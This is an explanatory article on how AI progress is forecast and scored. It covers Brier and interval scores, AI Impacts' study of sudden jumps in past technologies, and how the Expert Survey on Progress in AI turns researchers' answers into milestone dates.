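# Forecasting AI progress: the methods and track records of AI Impacts and other forecasters

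## What a forecast about AI is and how it is scored

AI forecasting means predicting when artificial intelligence systems will reach given abilities, how fast they will improve and which events will follow. Forecasters include academics, nonprofit research groups, AI companies and hobbyists. They survey researchers, model the growth of computing power, extend measured trends and collect probabilities from volunteers on websites. Much of the interest centers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked and revised by people, found that estimates of AGI's arrival had moved in five years from the middle of the century toward the near term. By early 2026,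 prediction markets and computing-power models pointed to the 2030s, while the survey of AI researchers that the review relied on gave 2047.

None of those dates has arrived, so nobody can check the forecasts directly. To judge how far to trust a forecaster, we have to look at smaller claims whose outcomes are already known. The tools for scoring those claims come largely from weather forecasting, where the outcome is usually known by the next day.

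### Kinds of forecast

A forecaster can give the probability that an AI system will be able to do the work of a professional programmer by a fixed date, say 40% by the end of 2029. She can instead forecast a quantity on a fixed date, such as the percentage of tasks in a programming test that the best system will complete on December 31, 2027. She can forecast when AI will reach that ability, ideally by assigning probabilities to a range of years. Or she can write a scenario, a story in which one development leads to the next.

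A date forecast contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible deadline, because the total probability a forecaster puts on the years up to 2029 is her probability of "yes by the end of 2029". Scenarios are harder to grade. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story offers specific hypotheses, which he thinks are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

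### Resolution criteria

Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when someone rules on its answer, and the written rules for deciding it are called resolution criteria. For example, a forecaster might predict that "AI will be able to do a programmer's job by 2030." If AI systems write nearly all the code at large companies in 2030, but people still decide what to build and check the results, reasonable readers would disagree about whether AI had reached this milestone. Some would also ask whether "by 2030" meant the start or end of the year.

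A more precise version might read, "Before January 1, 2030, a single AI system completes at least 80 of 100 unpublished programming tasks, each of which took experienced professionals between one and five working days. The system receives written instructions and no further human help. An organization independent of the developer runs the test and publishes the result. If nobody has run such a test by the deadline, the question resolves No." Two people applying this rule would nearly always agree on the outcome. But the question is narrower than the original, since a system could pass the test and still be unable to do the job. It could also resolve No when a capable system exists but nobody has tested it.

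Many of the terms used in AI forecasts are hard to define precisely. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere reports that his fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI". Even a count of computing operations per dollar depends on the numerical precision of the operations and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts once or twice. Sarma and colleagues note that two definitions of full machine competence in a single survey of AI researchers produced median dates 69 years apart. They also suspect that the narrow, checkable targets on forecasting platforms lead to earlier dates than the broader definitions in surveys.

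### Medians, modes and intervals

Suppose a forecaster puts 10% of her probability for the programmer milestone on 2027, 18% on 2028, 14% on 2029, 10% on 2030 and smaller amounts on each later year, with 10% left for after 2045 or never. Her mode, the most likely year, is 2028. Her median is 2030, the year her cumulative probability passes 50%. The mode often comes before the median in forecasts of AI milestones, because a milestone can't arrive earlier than today but can be delayed for decades.

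Confusing the mode with the median has caused errors. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was close to its authors' modal year for the arrival of an AI that outperforms human coders, but the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 for AGI when the scenario came out in April 2025. Several newspapers later reported a delay by comparing the old mode with newer medians, a mistake that Lifland and his colleagues corrected in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

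The median also has a technical advantage. If a judge grades a single date by how many years it misses, a forecaster minimizes her expected error by reporting her true median. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) point out in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, a paper on flood and wind forecasts for Australia's weather bureau, that no scoring rule gives her the same incentive to report her true mode.

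Forecasters also give probability intervals. In the invented example, the 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045, with a 10% chance on each side. The usual check is coverage, which means that over many questions, 80% intervals should contain the true answer about 80% of the time. If only 9 of a forecaster's 20 intervals do, she is overconfident. Forecasters can easily game coverage with huge intervals, so Taggart and colleagues describe a score that penalizes both width and misses. For an 80% interval, the penalty is a tenth of the width plus the distance by which the truth falls outside. An interval from 2028 to 2040 gets a penalty of 1.2 points if the event comes in 2032 and 4.2 if it comes in 2043. A narrower interval from 2030 to 2034 gets 0.4 if the event comes in 2032 and 9.4 if it comes in 2043.

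### Conditions, base rates and superforecasters

Many AI forecasts are conditional, meaning they apply only if a stated condition holds, such as no deliberate slowdown by governments. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and gives a slowdown a 30% chance. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Quoting the 60% without its condition overstates her view, and nobody can score the 60% forecast if a slowdown happens. Sempere notes that forecasts of risks can also become impossible to check, because a high probability of disaster may prompt people to prevent it, and then nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise.

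A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters commonly start from one and adjust. The hard part is choosing the cases. Sempere gives the example of a startup founder, who could look at the success rate of all startups, of all new businesses, or of startups founded by friends. For something without close precedent, such as a machine that can do any job, the choice of comparison may largely determine the forecast.

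A superforecaster is a person chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research drew on a tournament program that began in 2010. Most superforecasters are generalists with no special knowledge of AI. They also don't always agree about AI. According to Sempere, his own group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, expected more transformation from AI than the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a study of existential risk.

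### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score measures each forecast separately. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better.

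| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports 30% expects a score of 0.21, but if she reports 10% she expects a worse score of 0.25. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting their true beliefs. Some plausible scores are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, shows that if players simply earned the probability they gave to the correct answer, someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would do better on average by saying 5% than by giving the true 17%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper and penalizes confident wrong forecasts much more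 heavily.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts. His version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and his figures are double modern ones. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time, the true frequency, would have given a worse score of 0.42. Judging a forecaster's skill requires this comparison with the base rate as well as the score itself.

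Raw scores can mislead because questions differ in difficulty. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A low average may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, and two forecasters' averages are comparable only if they answered the same questions.

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal election. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them wins. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her forecast is less well calibrated on this set but far more useful, and its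 Brier score is lower, and therefore better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

### Scoring a date before it arrives

A date forecast gives a probability for every deadline, so it can be partly scored each time a deadline passes. Suppose that at the start of 2024 Ana put 60% on the programmer milestone arriving by the end of 2025, and Ben put 10% on it. The milestone did not arrive by then, so Ana's Brier score for that date is 0.36 and Ben's is 0.01. Adding up these scores for every date up to today gives the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. Taggart and colleagues show that this score stays proper when the event has yet to happen. A logarithmic alternative for events that have not happened yet uses only the probability that each forecaster left for later dates. Ana left 40%, for a penalty of 0.92, and Ben left 90%, for a penalty of 0.11.

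Neither method can score the part of a forecast that covers future dates. If Cho also gave 10% by the end of 2025, and the same probabilities as Ben for earlier dates, they would get the same score, even if Ben's median were 2032 and Cho's were 2070.

One outcome also does little to test a low probability. Suppose Ben gives an event a 10% chance, Ana gives it 30%, and a reader initially trusts them equally. If the event doesn't happen, which Ben thought 90% likely and Ana 70%, the reader's confidence in Ben should rise only from 50% to 56%. If it does happen, the reader's confidence in Ana should rise to 75%, which is still far from refuting Ben. Ten such events aren't decisive either. If they are independent and each has exactly a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none of them occurs. Stronger claims are easier to test. When one forecaster says 2% and another says 50%, a single occurrence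 favors the second by 25 to 1.

### Three traps in reading a track record

Questions that have already resolved are a biased sample. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes on any day until then but No only at the deadline. The same is true of any question of the form "Will AI do this before 2040?", so nearly all such questions that have resolved by 2026 resolved Yes. Grading only those favors whoever predicted the earliest dates. Taggart and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated product failures. One simulated forecaster used the correct probabilities, and another had the same information but consistently predicted failure too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those alone, the forecaster that predicted failure too soon scored 0.237 and the correct one 0.315, where lower is better. When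 the researchers also counted the products that had not yet failed, measuring time only up to six months, the correct forecaster did better, with 0.232 against 0.275. The remedy for AI questions is to grade every question at a date fixed in advance, including those where nothing has happened.

Ten questions may carry little more information than one if their answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about American policy in 2025, many of which depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both results. A forecaster who bets everything on one winner scores very well half the time and very badly otherwise, so the top of a leaderboard tends to fill up with people who gambled and got lucky. In AI, a single advance in training methods could raise test scores, company revenue and investment together, and someone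 who foresaw only that advance would look right about all three. Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments for this reason, though nobody can remove the problem entirely when one surprise affects a whole field.

Skill over months may also fail to carry over to decades. Sempere suggests that short-range forecasters learn habits, such as assuming that things will change slowly, that work well for a while and then fail. Consider a disaster with a 2% chance each year. Someone who forecasts 0% will have a better Brier score than someone who forecasts 2% in every year until it strikes. Over fifty years with one disaster, the 0% forecaster averages 0.0200 and the 2% forecaster 0.0196, which is almost a tie. The evidence on long-range skill is thin. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out, yet a later study of slow-moving political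 variables found a Brier score of 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 25 years. If the variables seldom changed, though, a forecaster who knew only that 8% of them would change could do about as well. As Sarma and colleagues stress, no forecasts about AGI have resolved, and there is no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers or superforecasters.

### The cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, searched the history of other technologies for sudden jumps, to learn how common they are. The group also ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and converted thousands of researchers' answers into dates. The researchers gave dates for narrower tasks too, and by late 2026 enough of those dates had passed for a first grading. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 used the computing power of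 the human brain to estimate when people could afford to train a system of comparable scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can complete and extends the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to panels of experts and superforecasters, and leaves some of the questions for a later panel to judge. On Metaculus and similar platforms, crowds of volunteers or traders produce a probability that changes with the news. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a single detailed story and built models of when AI will take over programming.

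## AI Impacts and its study of sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts is a small research project in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace, who leads it, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, started it in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes by writing out the argument for each in a structured form. According to AI Impacts, the founders turned to AI when they realized that many people, including themselves, were making decisions about it based on little research.

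The project has always had modest funding. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced two grants totaling about $58,000, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, has since made six grants totaling about $1.5 million, ranging from $32,000 in 2016 to $620,000 in 2023. AI Impacts listed four full-time staff in October 2023, but by late 2026 it listed Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support roles.

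AI Impacts breaks questions that nobody can research directly into smaller ones that somebody can. For example, whether AI progress will suddenly leap ahead as machines approach human ability depends partly on how often other technologies have leaped ahead, which can be studied in historical records of ships, bridges, explosives and chess programs. Each question has its own page on a public wiki, with links up to the larger question and down to the data, so a reader who doubts a conclusion can trace it to a particular number. The staff revise pages when they find mistakes. The founders first tried to lay out everything as formal arguments, but found that format fragile. Other branches of the wiki cover the cost of computing and the computing power of the human brain.

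### Do experts make better predictions?

One early project asked whether AI experts know anything useful about when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had examined 95 published predictions in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now hosts AI Impacts, had paid two people to collect the predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts contradicted each other, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often said AI was 15 to 25 years away.

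The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the dataset had no column for who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of its eight possible entries was "expert authority". That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three other people appeared in both groups.

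Both of the original researchers accepted the correction. Sotala (2016) argued in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title as Grace's, that their broader conclusion still stood because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research suggested that expertise would be very hard to develop in this area.

AI Impacts also reanalyzed the predictions. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the researchers cut the list to 65, mostly by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeat predictions by one person within ten years. They then converted each statement into the first year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI would more likely than not exist. The median of these years was 2037. This conversion tends to make people look more cautious than they are, since someone who says AI will "obviously" exist by the year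 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

The table gives the medians for predictions published since 2000. The last two columns come from Stuart Armstrong's reanalysis, which Grace published with her correction.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
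| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, though the samples are tiny. The table doesn't show who was more accurate, because most of these dates are still in the future. The few older predictions by AI researchers did badly. Seven of them published dates before 2000, and their median was 1988.

The gap between AGI researchers and other forecasters may be due more to who joins the field than to what they know. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so even if outsiders' errors cancel out, the insiders' average will be too early. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument but leaves open how large the bias is. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. That is a reason to survey researchers instead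 of collecting quotations, and AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI within their own lifetimes, as there was almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted time to AI.

Overall, AI Impacts judged predictions about AI to be less reliable than many other kinds, though still potentially informative.

### Measuring a jump

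Extending a past trend would give forecasters little warning if AI were to make decades of progress in a single step. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, AI Impacts tried to find out how often other technologies have made such jumps.

The team collected around ninety suggested examples of sudden progress. It asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and, according to the magazine Discover, offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. About fifty remain unexamined or unfinished, often for lack of data. For the others, the researchers chose something to measure, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and gathered its record values through history.

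They expressed the size of a jump in years:

jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a hypothetical example of how to measure a jump. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The team recorded every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". Because elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend does not count as having jumped.

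The hardest part is deciding what the old trend was. The researchers normally assumed a straight line or an exponential curve, and chose between them by eye. If progress sped up, they waited for two fast steps in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it broke clearly from a well-established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a record that seems fifty years ahead of the trend may only mean that the data were a poor basis for predicting progress.

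AI Impacts applied this method to high-temperature superconductors. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, and it worked only below 4.2 kelvin, or about −269°C. Over the following decades they raised the record temperature by about 0.41 K a year. Many physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductors above roughly 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, and in 1987 they found another, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, that worked above 90 K. At 0.41 K a year, that 60 K improvement would have taken about 146 years, but it took one. AI Impacts used more exact temperatures and calculated a jump of 140 years.

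### How often technologies jumped

The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Some inventions caused jumps in several trends at once, so there were fewer events than jumps.

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 10 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
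| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in the last column: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇. Grace expected that more checking might change the list by one or two entries and would be surprised if it changed by more than three.

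Some famous inventions did not count as robust jumps. Penicillin produced no ten-year jump in American syphilis deaths or cases. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data were too poor for Grace to call the jump robust. Neither of the two AI trends had a ten-year jump. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a lead of four or five years around 2007 stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was less than ten years ahead on the main image-labeling contest, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

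The size of a jump depends heavily on what is measured and which past trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they may have been no cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that warships of the period actually followed.

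Anyone can construct a measurement that contains a jump, so AI Impacts tried to exclude contrived ones, such as the number of live fish in Times Square or weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street. Of the 38 trends it kept, 16 tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. The six trends closer to a product's purpose had two jumps, neither equal to 100 years or more of progress.

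AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a reason to expect this pattern. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 meters a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first gun to do so would be much better but also much more expensive, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. This is a theoretical argument, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well history supports it.

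Jumps can also come from a threshold in something other than the thing being measured. The Wright brothers' first airplane flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record ocean liners of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend. But airplanes lacked the range, and they kept getting faster while ships held the record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they beat the ships by a factor of about four, which put them 351 years ahead of the trend. A forecaster who tracked airplane speeds and ranges as well as crossing times could have anticipated the jump. Grace makes the same point about ballistic missiles, which can only reach another continent if they travel at several thousand miles an hour.

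A bigger problem is how AI Impacts found its cases. People suggested technologies because they seemed to have improved suddenly, so the sample contains far more jumps than a random one would. AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The bound is only approximate because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps outside that period.

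Even if we accept the sample, it gives several possible base rates. About a third of the trends had a robust jump of 100 years or more. The average rate was about 0.1% per year, or 2% over two decades. But these jumps supplied 14% of the progress in the average trend, and that figure may be the better guide to whether a particular level of ability will arrive in a sudden jump. The yearly rate also depends on how many ancient centuries, when records were sparse and little happened, the researchers included.

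### Would advanced AI be different?

On its page about AGI, AI Impacts concludes that none of the arguments the team had seen gave good reason to expect a large jump in AI beyond what one would expect of any technology. The team calls the question open and notes that many thinkers disagree. It also calls the base rate "extremely low", but it wrote that when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020, with the larger count, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. AI Impacts' skepticism about a jump in AI therefore depends mostly on the arguments about AI itself, and less on historical frequency than the page suggests.

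The best-known argument for a jump is that AI could help to improve AI. Each advance would then make the next one faster, and progress could accelerate out of control. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world, so we need a specific reason to think that this one would. It says it would change its mind if someone built a quantitative model, using measured relationships, that showed very fast growth. Such a loop might not count as a jump by the project's definition, because each step could be only slightly larger than the last while the whole process took months. The investigation measures single leaps, so a low rate of leaps in the past is weak evidence against a fast feedback loop.

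Another argument for sudden progress in AI comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans have built cities. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* presents the view that this hints at a threshold beyond which a mind suddenly becomes far more capable. AI Impacts answers that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for physics or engineering. If it had been selecting for those, there might have been a series of apes that were gradually better at them. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to much better individual brains. The project says it would take the argument more seriously if research showed that individual humans are radically superior to apes on some measure that evolution had plausibly been selecting for.

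AI Impacts argues that copying the first AGI onto many computers at once would magnify a jump that had already happened but wouldn't cause one, even though it looks like a huge increase in the world's intelligence. Companies can copy any software, it points out, and a new program usually replaces one that was nearly as good. Other people expect a jump because they believe intelligence depends on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts thinks that society has discovered many simple things before, and that large jumps have still been rare.

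These replies generally put the burden of proof on those who think AI is special, which is reasonable if past technologies are a fair comparison. The two sides disagree about whether they are. None of the technologies in the sample could do research on its own successor, so data about bridges and superconductors can't settle that part of the argument.

### Jumps and changes of pace

Forecasts can also fail because a trend's rate of progress changes. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at some point changed their rate quite sharply, and in 14 of those 15, at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. In superconductors, for example, the record temperature went from rising 0.41 K a year to rising 5.7 K a year. If the pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress to remain faster than it was before.

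Progress can also speed up sharply without a single large jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the time jet-propelled cars appeared, and then by 164 miles per hour a year, but no single car was ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier records.

AI had a recent jump of this kind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many standardized tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 125.8 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By June 2024 the best score was 130.0, a rise of about 3.3 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, which scored 135.9. The gain of 5.9 points equals about 1.8 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' formula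 subtracts the three months that had passed, so the jump was about 1.5 years.

That is far short of ten years. Epoch's scores change between editions, but only by tenths of a point, which makes little difference here. Treating o1-preview and its successor as a single jump doesn't reach ten years either. The full version of o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and the whole rise since June was worth about 3.7 years of earlier progress. Subtracting the six months that had passed leaves a jump of a little over three years.

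The size of the jump depends on the starting point. GPT-4 had a long lead over its rivals, so a line drawn from its release begins at a high point and probably understates the usual pace. Epoch estimated that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Measured against that faster pace, o1-preview was only half a year ahead.

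A jump of ten years' progress would in any case have been nearly impossible. Even at the slower rate, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 164, close to the 167 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored two years later. An index that combines many tests may also hide sudden gains on some of them, and Grace suspected, but was not sure, that broad measures are generally smoother than narrow ones.

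The change of pace has mattered much more. AI Impacts' rule would start a new trend after o1, because it was the second fast step in a row, and progress has stayed fast since. Epoch put the rise at 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. A forecaster in June 2024 who extended the line from GPT-4 would have expected a best score of about 137 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra beat that by about 30 points, or nine years of progress at the old rate. With the pace implied by Epoch's estimate, she would have expected about 148 and been about two and a half years behind.

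## How AI Impacts surveys AI researchers and turns answers into dates

People who cite AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) usually quote one number, the year by which researchers as a group see a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the latest round, that year was 2042. AI Impacts calculates it from many separate answers, and some of its choices in that calculation can move the result by decades.

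### Whom the survey reaches

AI Impacts surveys researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them only from NeurIPS and ICML, two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and emailed everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 of them took part, and that researchers from the new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

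Katja Grace explained the rest of the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025 to answer critics. The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people with strong feelings about AI safety would have no special reason to accept or refuse. AI Impacts announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and has paid about 2,000 researchers in many countries $50 each for about 15 minutes of their time. Before each launch, the team asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer the questions, to learn how they interpret the wording.

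Each respondent sees only part of the survey, because software assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This lets AI Impacts ask about many more things. In 2023, for example, each person estimated when AI would be able to do 4 of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, so each task got about 250 estimates. The numbers are small because few people were shown each question, though some readers concluded that respondents had skipped questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and even the most-skipped question got answers from 90%.

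### Two definitions and two ways of asking

The survey has two questions about machines that can do everything people do. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts says exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what companies would adopt. It also asks them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the HLMI date is a conditional forecast.

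The survey's definition of HLMI sets a high bar and is easy to misreport. In their review, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person, a standard machines could meet much earlier.

The other question is about the full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when this is true of every occupation. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Finally, they give a date for FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

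AI Impacts also splits respondents between two question framings, and each person keeps the same one throughout. Half get the fixed-probabilities framing and estimate how many years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half get the fixed-years framing and estimate the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

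Fixed-years answers were systematically later than fixed-probabilities answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though respondents were assigned to the two groups at random. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw 2023 answers. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. After AI Impacts turned the answers into curves, the 50% point was 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away for the fixed-years group. AI Impacts pools the two groups, so its published dates fall between the two groups' dates.

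### From three answers to a curve

To combine these answers, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three points, giving the probability that the milestone will have arrived by any future date. The curves are gamma curves, which statisticians often use to model waiting times. Each has a shape, which controls how slowly the probability builds up at the start, and a scale, which stretches the curve over more or fewer years. AI Impacts chooses the shape and scale that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the person's probabilities.

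Consider two invented respondents. Maya gets the fixed-probabilities framing and says HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. A curve with shape 3 and scale 3.74 years comes very close:

probability by year *t* = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = *t* ÷ 3.74

At 4, 10 and 20 years, it gives 9%, 50% and 90%. Omar gets the fixed-years framing. He gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. A simpler curve with shape 1 and scale 92 years matches his answers to the nearest percent:

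probability by year *t* = 1 − e^(−*t* ÷ 92)

Omar never said when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%. His curve reaches 50% at 64 years, but only because the formula extends his answers beyond the 40 years he considered.

AI Impacts then takes the average of the curves at each year.

| Years from the survey | Maya | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
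| 17 | 83% | 17% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 35% | 68% |
| 148 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% at 17 years, while Maya's reaches it at 10 and Omar's at 64. The early rise in the curve comes mostly from Maya's forecast, because she expects HLMI soon. Once her probability is close to 100%, nearly all further rise comes from Omar's. If he had given HLMI no chance of arriving this century, the average could not have risen above 50% in that time, however certain Maya was.

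A few respondents name enormous numbers of years, which pull up the average. When Adamczewski averaged the raw answers for a 50% chance of FAOL, he got about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

### What the reanalysis changed

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data in December 2024. One of his complaints is that a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. The method also treats equal gaps in percentage points as equally bad, though going from 90% to nearly 100% is a much bigger change of opinion than going from 50% to 60%. As a result, the software sometimes fits two points well and ignores the third. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he checked.

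He replaced the gamma curves with curves he designed to match all three answers exactly. The combined forecast barely changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable. So the gamma curve distorts some individuals' views, but it doesn't explain the survey's dates.

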